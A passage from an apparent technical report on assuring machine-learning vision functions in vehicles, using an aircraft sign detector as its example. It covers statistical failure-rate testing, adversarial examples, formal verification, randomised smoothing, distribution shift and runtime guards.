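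The proposal also needs an argument that automated cars have the same kinds of crashes as human drivers. An automated car that fails to recognise a pedestrian may not brake at all, so automated cars could crash less often and still kill more people. Disengagements, when the automation gives up control or the safety driver takes over, are even more frequent than crashes but harder to interpret. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the Californian figures don't record the type of road, that drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a car, and that some manufacturers leave out interventions they consider unnecessary.

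Another reply questioned Kalra and Paddock's starting point, which treats the car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post by one of the researchers who later reworked their problem, calls it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. Its author still concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. Neither reply makes very low failure rates testable. Developers therefore have to surround the learned function with other safeguards, so that the function itself only has to meet a modest limit on its failure rate.

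### Adding evidence about nearby inputs

Since extra trials cost so much, some researchers try to learn more from each image they have. Burton gives a reason to want this. A pass rate would be a good estimate if all inputs were equally likely to cause a failure and the test covered enough of them, but failures of learned functions concentrate in particular inputs. The reliability model of Dong and colleagues therefore combines the operational profile with local robustness, meaning how the network behaves on slightly altered versions of an image. It estimates the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from operation, in four steps:

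1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every image in a cell should have the same correct label. This relies on an observation about standard image collections, that images with different labels lie at least a distance $2r$ apart. The cells have a radius smaller than $r$.
2. Estimate the share of operation $w_i$ that falls into each cell, using kernel density estimation.
3. Sample altered images at random within each cell and record the fraction $\lambda_i$ that the network gets wrong. If the cell contains labelled data, their label is the correct answer. If it contains conflicting labels, set $\lambda_i$ to 1. If it is empty, take the network's most frequent answer as correct.
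4. Add up $\lambda = \sum_i w_i\lambda_i$, and combine the uncertainties of the individual estimates into an upper confidence limit.

The sum is the same as for the groups of weather and light in the operational profile, only with far smaller groups.

Dong and colleagues first tried the model on points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The network misclassified 1.8% of the test points, but the model estimated an error probability of 0.49%, with an upper limit that also rounds to 0.49%. On a sparser data set, the test error was 8.0% and the estimate was 0.83%. They attribute the lower estimates to the robustness of these networks.

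That explanation is not enough. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the model's data are assumed to, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the same probability, and an upper limit far below the test error should worry a reviewer. The rule for empty cells is a likely cause. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, its answer is still treated as correct under this rule, and no error is counted. The published limits also fit the paper's formula only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the first limit rises to about 0.88%, still less than half the test error.

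Images have too many cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues used a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the profile in that compressed space, and examined a random sample of neighbourhoods around known images. They tested this on handwritten digits, small photographs of ten kinds of object, and pictures from a simulated underwater vehicle. In all three cases, adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, lowered the estimated error probability. On a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs, it also lowered the mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, a loss that a robustness score alone would not show. Dong and colleagues warn that losing this much accuracy can make the network less reliable overall.

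The calculation assumes that the distance $r$ exists and can be found from the data, that the data follow the operational profile, and that each cell has a single correct label. It also assumes that the network beats random guessing in every cell, that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. For images, it further assumes that nearly all the uncertainty comes from sampling only some of the neighbourhoods. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers normally collect balanced data that do not follow the profile, that independence is hard to justify, and that a network may perform worse than chance across a whole region.

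For the sign detector, the model could supplement the per-image test by showing that small disturbances such as sensor noise rarely turn a detection into a miss. It provides little evidence about rain or low sun, which can change an image by much more than the radius of a cell. A thousand altered copies of one dry-weather image, like a thousand frames of the same sign, are evidence about only that sign in dry weather. The model also treats successive inputs as independent and covers only classification, so it cannot support the limit per approach.

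### Simulated approaches

A simulator can produce 15,000 approaches without any flights. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the team controls the environment, can stage accidents without risk, can repeat a run exactly, and can trace where a fault occurred. But the modelled camera may not match the resolution or timing of the real one, and the simulation may omit effects such as a bumpy surface. Running the simulation on the actual flight hardware removes some of these doubts, but the images are still artificial. Real trials include unplanned events, but the trials are hard to repeat and the cause of a failure is harder to find.

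A larger simulation only gives a more precise miss rate for the simulated airport. Suppose the function completes a million simulated approaches and 500 real ones without a miss. The upper limit on the miss rate is 3×10⁻⁶ for the simulated approaches but 0.6% for the real ones, thirty times what the requirement allows. The developer could recreate each real approach in the simulator and check that the results agree, but after 500 agreements the upper limit on the disagreement rate would also be 0.6%. Bringing that below 10⁻⁴ would take 30,000 real approaches, twice as many as the direct test.

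Simulation is therefore poor evidence that a failure rate is very low, although a simulated failure, such as one in artificial snow, can show which real images to collect. For the looser per-image limit of 10%, a few hundred real approaches may be enough to show that the simulated miss rate is about right. Dong and colleagues, who simulated their own underwater tests, set three conditions for using simulation as evidence: the developer can justify the simulation's fidelity, the scenarios cover enough of the intended use, and at least some real testing confirms the results.

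### Ways a good result can mislead

All of these calculations account only for chance in drawing the sample. The simplest way to invalidate them is to reuse a test set. Suppose a developer tests 20 networks, each with a true miss probability of 11%, on the same 1,000 independent images. If the networks' errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one network misses 10% or less, and the developer will naturally submit that one. If the candidates exist before the test, the developer can correct for this with a moderately larger test set. Replacing $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2\times 20/\delta)$ in Hoeffding's bound raises Pai's 26,393 images to 36,794.

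Reusing verification data requires more images when each result influences the next network. After 50 rounds in which the developers learn only "pass" or "fail", they could have arrived at any of about 2⁵⁰ networks, and the bound on the number of images needed rises to roughly 147,000. If they see which images the network missed, there is no practical way to correct for the reuse. An independent team should therefore hold the verification data, log every use, tell the developers as little as possible about the results, and keep a second set for the final version.

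Developers can also tune the test itself. If the function misses four signs in 20,000 approaches, the upper limit is 4.6×10⁻⁴ and it fails. Someone looks at the four recordings and decides that the signs were too dirty to fall within the operational design domain. Without those recordings, the upper limit is 1.5×10⁻⁴ and the function passes. The exclusions may be right, but the person deciding must apply the same rule to all 20,000 recordings without knowing which signs the function missed.

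A test set from the same collection as the training data gives a precise but wrong estimate of the failure rate in operation. Bloomfield and colleagues report on a traffic-light detector whose training images came from Germany, the United States and Brazil. Its average precision was 0.85 on a German test set, 0.51 on an American one and 0.55 on a Brazilian one. Testing on more German images would have made the 0.85 more precise, but no better as an estimate of the detector's performance in California.

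A test of the whole function with no misses may provide almost no evidence about the most dangerous conditions. If wet nights make up 2% of operation, 15,000 approaches that follow the profile include only 300 on wet nights. With no misses, the upper limit for that group is 1%, fifty times the overall limit. Lowering it to the overall limit would take another 14,700 wet-night approaches without a miss, and few projects can run that many for every group. The safety case should give the number of approaches and the upper limit for each group, so that a reviewer can see which conditions the test hardly covers.

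## Adversarial examples and what it means to minimise them

Even a test on 15,000 approaches covers only images that the camera recorded. In 2013, researchers found that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing an image so slightly that people saw no difference. Such images, called adversarial examples, hardly ever arise by chance, so a test that follows the operational profile will almost certainly not contain them. A safety case needs a separate argument about them, often a claim that the developer has "minimised" them. The safety case must define what the developer has minimised, and for which images, before anyone can check that claim.

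### A change of bounded size

Let $h$ be the trained network, $f$ the target function and $x$ an image that the network gets right. The altered image $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x+\delta) = f(x), \qquad h(x+\delta) \neq h(x)$$

In words, the change $\delta$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$ and alters the network's answer but not the correct answer. Researchers mostly measure the size of the change with one of two norms. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Values here run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so one grey level is 1/255.

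A classifier is robust at an image $x$ if no change to $x$ of size up to $\varepsilon$ alters its output. This definition comes from *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) by AVSI, an aerospace research institute, with project members from Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US aviation regulator. The property is also called pointwise robustness, because it concerns one image at a time. AVSI points out that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere, because there must be a boundary between "sign" and "no sign", and images on that boundary change class at the slightest disturbance. A robustness claim therefore refers to a particular set of images, and a network that is robust on one set may not be robust on a slightly different one.

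Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across the many values in an image. Suppose the network's score for "sign" were a weighted sum of $n$ values, with weights all of the same size $w$. Changing every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by $\varepsilon w n$. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only $\varepsilon w\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 values, so the deliberate change has 388 times the effect of the random one. Many real networks behave roughly like weighted sums when their inputs change only slightly.

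Testing with random noise therefore provides almost no evidence about what an attacker could do, and finding an adversarial example close to an image provides very little evidence about how often noise will cause a miss.

### Attackers, disturbances and wrong features

People worry about adversarial examples for different reasons, and each reason calls for its own claim.

A deliberate attacker might alter a sign so that the camera misses it, or put up something that the camera wrongly detects as a sign. AVSI calls an attack on a finished system an evasion attack and the corruption of training data a poisoning attack. An attacker may know the network in full ("white box") or only be able to guess at it ("black box"). The developer has to state in the claim which attacker they have considered.

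For the sign detector, a crude attack may be worse than a subtle one. Pilots can still read a sign when a small sticker stops the camera from recognising it, but neither they nor the camera can read a sign covered by a tarpaulin. In an aircraft that relied on automatic braking with nobody watching, the two attacks would be equally dangerous.

Natural disturbances such as rain, blur and sensor noise occur independently of the network's weaknesses, so the developer can measure how often they occur and test their effect. The usual method is to take images that the network gets right, add a disturbance at several severities and record the rise in the miss rate. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses this method with 15 kinds of disturbance at five severities each.

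Benchmarks of this kind give every severity the same weight, but a safety case should weight each severity by its frequency in the operational profile. Suppose the sign detector misses 4% of images with less than one pixel of blur from vibration, 7% with one to two pixels and 25% with two to three. The plain average is 12%, above the limit of 10%. If the three bands make up 60%, 30% and 10% of operation, the miss rate is 7.0% and the network passes. But if heavy vibration lasts for a whole approach, the function fails to confirm the sign on 1.4% of those approaches, even if misses are otherwise independent. Those approaches alone would produce seven times the permitted failures.

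If a tiny change makes the network miss a sign, the network may have learned a shortcut or, as AVSI warns, memorised its examples. The claim here concerns what the network responds to, and it matters even if nobody attacks an airport.

A fragile feature is not necessarily spurious. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on altered images whose labels all looked wrong to people, yet it did well on ordinary test images. The network had learned patterns that people cannot see but that do correlate with the correct label. Such a pattern might work well but then fail when the operator changes the camera.

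AVSI considers the source of a disturbance largely irrelevant, because an oversensitive system is unsafe whether an attacker or the weather exposes it. This is a fair reason to object to oversensitive networks, but the source still determines which evidence is relevant, because a network that withstands every natural disturbance in the test can still fail against a competent attacker.

### Attacks as tests

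The most direct evidence comes from attacking the network, which means searching for the change $\delta$ within the permitted size that most degrades its output. A successful attack gives the developer a definite counterexample, but an attack may fail only because the search was not good enough.

Attacks give an upper limit on robustness, and proofs give a lower one. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. If an attack breaks 300 of those and a proof covers another 500, it is unknown whether the remaining 150 are robust, so the network is both right and robust on between 50% and 65% of the images. A safety case that quotes only the 65% relies on the assumption that nobody will find a better attack.

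That assumption has often proved wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine published defences and found that seven made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Attacks designed for those seven defences broke six completely and one partially. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the people who attacked the network knew how its defence worked, how long they had, and whether they wanted to succeed.

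RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack, on every network so that results are comparable. One of its standard tasks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and allows each pixel value to change by up to eight grey levels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a network that classified about 94% of unaltered images correctly and about 74% under attack.

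They also estimated that people would get only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some of the changes make the object unrecognisable. In those cases the condition $f(x+\delta) = f(x)$ fails, and the altered image is not an adversarial example. Few developers check this condition. For a distant sign 20 pixels wide, a person should look at a sample of the altered images before anyone counts them as failures.

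### Adversarial training and its price

The usual defence is to train on attacked images. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $\ell$ small. Adversarial training makes the average of the worst nearby loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the training algorithm searches for damaging changes to the images, then adjusts the network to resist them. With ten search steps per batch, this takes roughly ten times as much computing as ordinary training. The resulting network mainly resists the kind and size of change it was trained on, so a network that resists small changes in every pixel may still fail on an object with a sticker on it.

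The more serious drawback of adversarial training is that it can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, as it did for Dong and colleagues' wheeled robot. Even a smaller loss than the robot's could make the sign detector unsafe. If adversarial training raised the miss probability on unaltered images from 8% to 13%, and misses were independent, the function would go from failing on one approach in 86,000 to one in 3,700, which would break its safety limit even with no attacker present.

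On the same figures, the training adds about 2.6 failures per 10,000 approaches, so it reduces the total only if it prevents more than 2.6 successful attacks per 10,000 approaches. An airport where someone tampers with a sign once in ten years would be safer with the original network. The training might reduce total failures for a car on public roads, where anyone can reach the signs.

### Formal verification

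The goal of formal verification is to prove that no harmful change exists. A verification tool takes the set of all images within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and calculates limits on each layer's outputs. If the score for "sign" is higher than the score for "no sign" across the whole set, the network is robust at $x$.

These limits are hard to keep tight. If a value lies between −1 and 1 and a later layer subtracts it from itself, the result is always 0. A method that tracks only ranges would give a range of −2 to 2, and over many layers such errors grow until the limits are useless. Better tools track how values depend on each other and split the problem into cases. A common type of unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, so a tool can treat the two cases separately. But 40 units that could be in either case give about a trillion combinations, so the tools have to rule out most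 of them without checking each one.

An annual competition compares neural-network verification tools. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, came first, ahead of Vibecheck from Stony Brook University and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eleven teams took part, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The benchmarks range from small collision-avoidance networks to large image classifiers.

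Each task in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A high ranking therefore shows that a tool beat its rivals, but not how many properties it proved, because the best tool on a hard benchmark might settle only a few tasks.

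Wrong answers are penalised because verification tools are software and can have bugs. Many proofs also treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, while a computer rounds at every step. This subtler problem led the organisers to change the rules in 2026. Under the earlier rules, a counterexample could miss the specification by a small tolerance and still count, so one tool could prove a property and another "refute" it, with both answers accepted. Counterexamples must now meet the limits on the input exactly. If the output meets its condition only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a computer executes the network. A safety case that cites a proof should therefore show that rounding on the aircraft's own hardware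 cannot overturn it.

Verification is most useful when people can write down what the network should do. For a collision-avoidance network, an engineer can state that it must not advise turning towards a nearby aircraft, and a tool can check this over a whole range of positions and speeds. The sign detector has no such rule, so the tools can prove little about it beyond robustness around individual images.

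### What a smoothing certificate proves

Randomised smoothing works for networks that are too large for formal verification, because it needs only their outputs. It builds a new classifier around the network. The developer adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be a lower limit on the probability of that answer under noise, and $p_B$ an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an $L_2$ norm below

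$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The proof relies on the fact that a change $\delta$ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud largely overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a shift of length $r$ reduces the probability of the leading answer to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$ and raises that of the runner-up to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. These two probabilities are equal when $r = R$.

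With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. Each value runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the norm adds up changes over the whole image. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, a change of this size is 1.16/388, or about 0.003 per value, which is three quarters of one grey level. The certificate does not cover turning a single black pixel white, which changes three values by 1 each and has a norm of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. It also does not cover brightening the whole image by five grey levels, a change that few people would notice but that has a norm of 7.6.

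Within these limits the certificate is strong evidence. It covers every possible change of that size, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it also has conditions that are easy to overlook:

- It applies to one image. A thousand certificates for a thousand test images do not cover the next image from the camera.
- It guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that the answer is right. If the classifier misses a sign with great confidence, the certificate covers the miss.
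- It applies to the smoothed classifier. If the aircraft runs the plain network to save time, the certificate is irrelevant. With 100 noisy copies per image and ten images a second, the aircraft would have to run the network 1,000 times a second.
- It is statistical, because the developer estimates $p_A$ by sampling. To claim $p_A \ge 0.99$ with 99.9% confidence, 688 noisy copies must all give the same answer. Doubling the radius at the same $\sigma$ would take about 4.2 million.

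More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. A standard deviation of 0.5 is 128 grey levels, which would probably hide most of the detail in a distant sign. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the figure at a radius of 0.5 to 71% by using a separate network to remove the noise before classification.

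### Altered signs and commercial cars

A real attacker can put a sticker or a poster on a sign but cannot adjust the pixels inside a camera. Such physical attacks work well against research networks. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether they also work on cars that people can buy, using four models from best-selling US brands. They presented the results at a security conference in February 2025. The team tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars. The attacks were black-box, meaning that the team designed them on publicly available networks and hoped they would also work on the cars.

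Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source network and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over to other networks. Poor reproduction of the attacks probably doesn't explain the low rate, because on the networks they were designed for, two of the three reproduced attacks did about as well as in the original papers and one did better. Yet an attack that did succeed could succeed every time, including in one case where the original paper had reported a rate below 20%.

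A single average is therefore a poor summary, because the 30 combinations are not a random sample. An attacker who finds a combination that works will use it, so the relevant figure for the owner of an affected car is 100%.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the failure to a design feature they call spatial memorisation. Once one of these cars detects a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. When the team took this into account, the success rate of some hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

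The sign detector's rule of 6 detections in 12 images makes a different trade-off. The following table, calculated for this report, assumes that an attack has an independent 50% chance of fooling the network in each image.

| Rule for confirming a sign | Attack hides a real sign | Attack creates a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| One detection is enough | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| At least 6 detections in 12 images | 39% | 61% |

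Treating the 12 images as independent is optimistic for hiding attacks, because the same sticker is present in all of them. Even so, the table shows that the confirmation rule affects the result as much as the network does, so a robustness figure for the network alone could badly overstate or understate the robustness of the whole system. The sign detector's designers chose the rule with missed signs in mind, and would have to reconsider it if they also wanted to resist someone who puts up false signs.

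### How much weight robustness evidence deserves

Researchers disagree about what this evidence contributes to a safety case. The most sceptical view is in the formal verification chapter of *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), where Khlaaf and Ryan write that they fail to see any safety claim about an autonomous system that pointwise robustness can support. They argue that nobody can list all future inputs, so proofs around known images leave the rest uncovered. They add that the size $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary, and that two images at the same distance from the original can look very different to a person. They also point out that an attacker doesn't need an invisible change, because covering the sign works just as well.

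The chapter supports these points with arguments rather than measurements, and its description of tools that could handle networks with hundreds of units is out of date, since today's tools handle much larger ones. The objection about relevance still holds for the most important claim, because no number of certificates shows that a car will detect the next pedestrian.

But robustness evidence can support narrower claims. For example, the computer in the aircraft may round pixel values differently from the one used in training. A difference of at most half a grey level per value has an $L_2$ norm of at most 0.76 on a 224×224 image, which is inside the certified radius of 1.16. For the certified images, the certificate therefore proves that such rounding cannot change the answer. The same team, Bloomfield and colleagues, is also less dismissive of robustness evidence in its later templates.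 They suggest tests with small disturbances to address the doubt that an algorithm is unstable. They also cite work that uses formal verification of robustness as part of the prior confidence in a failure rate, before any evidence from road trials.

Burton and colleagues value adversarial examples as a way to find out whether a network has learned the wrong features. In 2017 they thought it unclear whether such examples would occur naturally or whether anyone would exploit them. They suggested checking what the network has learned with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the result. Using adversarial examples this way supports a claim about the development process, namely that the team looked for wrong features and dealt with those it found. It does not produce a failure rate, and finding fewer adversarial examples after a fix may only mean that they have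 become harder to find.

Pai would include fragility in the failure probability. The proposal, which he leaves for future work, splits the generalisation error into two parts:

$$R(h) = R^{(r)}(h) + R^{(g)}(h)$$

The first part covers failures due to disturbed or abnormal inputs, and the second covers all other failures on new images. Their sum must stay below the ceiling of 0.124. This split works very well for natural disturbances. If 5% of images have dirt on the lens, and the dirt makes the network miss 30% of the signs that it would otherwise detect, the dirt accounts for 0.015 of the 0.124. The developer can then compare the cost of cleaning the lens with the cost of improving the network.

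Security engineers rightly object that such frequencies are meaningless when there is an attacker, because an attacker chooses the inputs that do harm. Suppose someone puts an effective sticker on one sign that accounts for 2% of approaches. The function then fails on 2% of approaches for as long as the sticker stays there, which is 100 times the limit, and nobody could have predicted this from earlier recordings. The objection applies only to attackers, so it is no reason to stop weighting natural conditions such as rain by how often they occur.

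Most of the dispute disappears when each view is applied only to the claim it addresses. Pai's sum applies to disturbances, Burton's diagnostic to wrong features, and the security argument to attackers. The sceptics' warning applies to anyone who offers a certificate as evidence that the whole vehicle is safe. People still disagree about how much effort robustness deserves compared with, say, collecting more images of wet nights. For a sign detector with attentive pilots and a fenced airport, collecting those images should come first.

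### Wording the claim so that someone can check it

"Adversarial examples have been minimised" has no end point, because a developer can always search longer or train again. A usable claim names the changes it covers, the images, the way of searching and the limit. For the sign detector, the claims might read as follows (the numbers are invented):

- *Attack.* "An independent team that has the complete network and 30 working days, and may cover up to a tenth of a sign's surface, cannot make the function miss that sign on more than 5% of approaches."
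- *Disturbance.* "With blur of up to three pixels and dirt on up to 2% of the image, the miss rate is below 10% in every band of severity."
- *Wrong features.* "When testers erase the sign and leave everything else, the network reports a sign in fewer than 1% of images. The team has investigated every adversarial example found in development and recorded the cause, or recorded that it found none."

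The limit in the disturbance claim applies to each band separately because an average would hide the results under heavy vibration. Supporting the attack claim at 95% confidence takes 59 approaches without a miss, provided the approaches are independent and cover the different kinds of light and weather. That confidence applies only to the sticker the team tested. No statistical method covers designs the team did not think of, so the safety case also needs measures that do not depend on the network. For instance, if airport staff inspect every sign daily, an altered sign stays in place for a day at most.

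The word "minimised" can stay if the developer uses it to mean "as low as reasonably practicable". The safety case then lists the further measures that the team considered and why they rejected each one. A reviewer can check a reason such as "We did not use adversarial training because it would have raised the failure rate in normal operation more than twentyfold".

Someone must also be responsible for the claim about attacks. Bloomfield and colleagues list an undefined or unsuitable threat model among the doubts about their safety-monitor template, but treat resolving it as a security matter outside the template's scope. If the security team in turn treats the network's errors as a safety matter, nobody examines the attack. The claim also needs a date, because attacks improve while the network stays the same. In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues recommended that developers review their security-informed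 hazard analysis periodically and whenever they learn of a new threat.

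## Checking that operation matches what training assumed

A trained network stays the same after release, but airports, aircraft and rules change. The evidence in the safety case comes from images taken in a particular period, with a particular camera, at particular airports. Distribution shift between training and operation can make that evidence irrelevant even if no component fails.

### Kinds of shift

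One can split the probability that an image $x$ occurs with the correct answer $y$ in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

*Covariate shift* changes $P(x)$, the mix of images, but the correct answer for each image stays the same. *Label shift* changes $P(y)$, how often each answer is correct, but signs look the same as before. *Concept shift* changes $P(y\mid x)$, so the correct answer for the same image changes. Equipment changes can do as much damage as changes in the world, and the 2017 argument about a car's camera includes separate sub-goals for them.

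| What changes | Example for the sign detector | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An airport replaces its yellow floodlights with white ones | Signs look different at night, and the network may miss more of them |
| Frequency of each class | A new route passes four "no entry" signs per flight instead of two | Misses per flight double |
| Correct answer | The authorities rule that a sign with its lights off no longer applies | Some correct alerts become false alerts |
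| Execution platform | The aircraft's computer needs 150 ms per image instead of 100 ms | The network processes 8 images in the time allowed for 12 |
| Camera or lens | A 90-degree lens replaces the 60-degree one | A sign 85 m away shrinks from about 20 pixels to 11 |
| Mounting height | The camera moves from the nose gear to the tail fin | Signs appear lower in the image, against grass instead of sky |

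Pai divides a budget of 4×10⁻⁴ per flight between two signs, but the new route has four. If each is missed with probability 2×10⁻⁴, the total is twice the budget. Checking the images would not reveal this, because each image looks normal and the network misses the same share of signs as before. Nor would it reveal the ruling about unlit signs. Someone has to follow changes in routes and rules and compare them with the safety case.

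Pai's design includes a pre-processing step that keeps inputs in service consistent with those in training. This step could enlarge the images from the wider lens until the sign again spans 20 pixels, but it could not restore detail that the lens never captured. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network whose working group publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems, asks that the system tolerate operational inputs that are inconsistent with training. This objective applies to the whole system, and a developer can meet it partly by finding differences before release and partly by detecting them in service.

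### Before release

Comparing recordings from service with the training data takes little work because it needs no labels. The comparison should start with the operational design domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked a public collection of synthetic images for vision-based landing against the aircraft positions and angles that their domain allowed. They kept the 7,868 of 12,212 training images (64%) that were inside the domain and discarded the rest.

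For a measured property such as brightness, a simple comparison uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_z \big|F_{\text{train}}(z) - F_{\text{field}}(z)\big|$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of brightness in training and in the field. With 10,000 approaches in training and 400 from the field, a gap above about 0.07 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if both samples came from the same distribution. The test needs one brightness value per approach. Treating all 12 images of each approach as independent would lower the threshold to 0.02 and produce many false alarms. A real difference may be harmless, so the team should then check whether the miss rate depends on brightness.

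A model may perform worse in operation than in training even if the data distributions match, and one that works in many places can still do badly in the next. The software company Epic used patient data from three health systems to build a model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They found an area under the curve of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. This figure is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), and only 12% of its 6,971 alerts were right. The researchers used their own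 definition of sepsis, which may explain part of the difference from Epic's results.

The sign detector therefore needs trials at airports that played no part in its development. A few such trials give little evidence about airports in general. If the detector does well at three new airports picked at random, the upper 95% limit on the share of airports where it would do badly is still 63%. It is more practical to hold a trial at each new airport before switching the alert on there. The function can run in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without showing them to the crew. Three hundred approaches without a miss bring the upper 95% limit on the miss rate at that airport down to 1%. That limit is far above the miss rate the requirement allows, but it is low enough to rule out a gross problem.

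To check the execution platform, the team replays the same recordings on the training computer and the aircraft's computer, then compares the answers and the timing. Timing differences can matter more than rounding differences. If the aircraft's computer processes only 8 images in 1.2 seconds and the function still needs 6 detections, 3 misses make it fail. With a miss probability of 0.1 and independent misses, the function fails on 3.8% of approaches, which is 190 times the limit.

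Agreement between the two computers on 10,000 recorded approaches shows only, at 95% confidence, that they disagree on fewer than 3 in 10,000. That limit is above the function's whole allowance of 2 in 10,000. The team should therefore run the final test of 15,000 approaches on the aircraft's computer, so that it doesn't have to argue that the two are equivalent.

### Environment, health and behaviour guards

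Once the function is in service, a runtime monitor can check its inputs or outputs and trigger a fallback. Bloomfield and colleagues call such monitors guards and distinguish three types.

An *environment guard* checks whether the conditions around the function match those assumed in training. A dedicated sensor can detect large differences, such as a photocell for poor light, but subtle ones require several measurements together. For the sign detector, weather reports, position and speed establish whether the aircraft is inside the domain. Brightness and contrast give some idea of whether an image resembles the training data.

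A *health guard* checks the state of the network. It might compare the activity of the network's internal units with what is typical of correct detections. Another method, attribution-based confidence, finds the parts of the input that most influenced the answer, alters them at random in many copies, and counts how often the answer stays the same. An unfamiliar object may produce the same wrong answer in every copy, so Bloomfield and colleagues advise against using this method as an environment guard.

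A *behaviour guard* checks inputs and outputs against rules, such as that a sign cannot jump across the frame from one image to the next. A missed sign leaves nothing in the output to check, so the guard needs another source, such as the surveyed airport map. If the map shows a sign ahead and the detector has not confirmed it, the detector, the map or the aircraft's position is wrong.

In their template, Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards, because a guard needs more assurance than the component it checks. They also warn about common causes of failure. If a guard uses the same camera as the detector, a dirty lens can affect both.

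### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one image in 1,000 is outside the domain, and a monitor flags 95% of those images but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 100,000 images, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 that are outside the domain and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 inside it. Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are right:

$$\Pr(\text{outside}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019$$

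Only about 2% of the alarms are right. At ten images a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds, and any crew would soon ignore the alarms. For half of them to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 0.1% of normal images. The absence of an alarm is more reliable, since only about one in 19,000 unflagged images is outside the domain.

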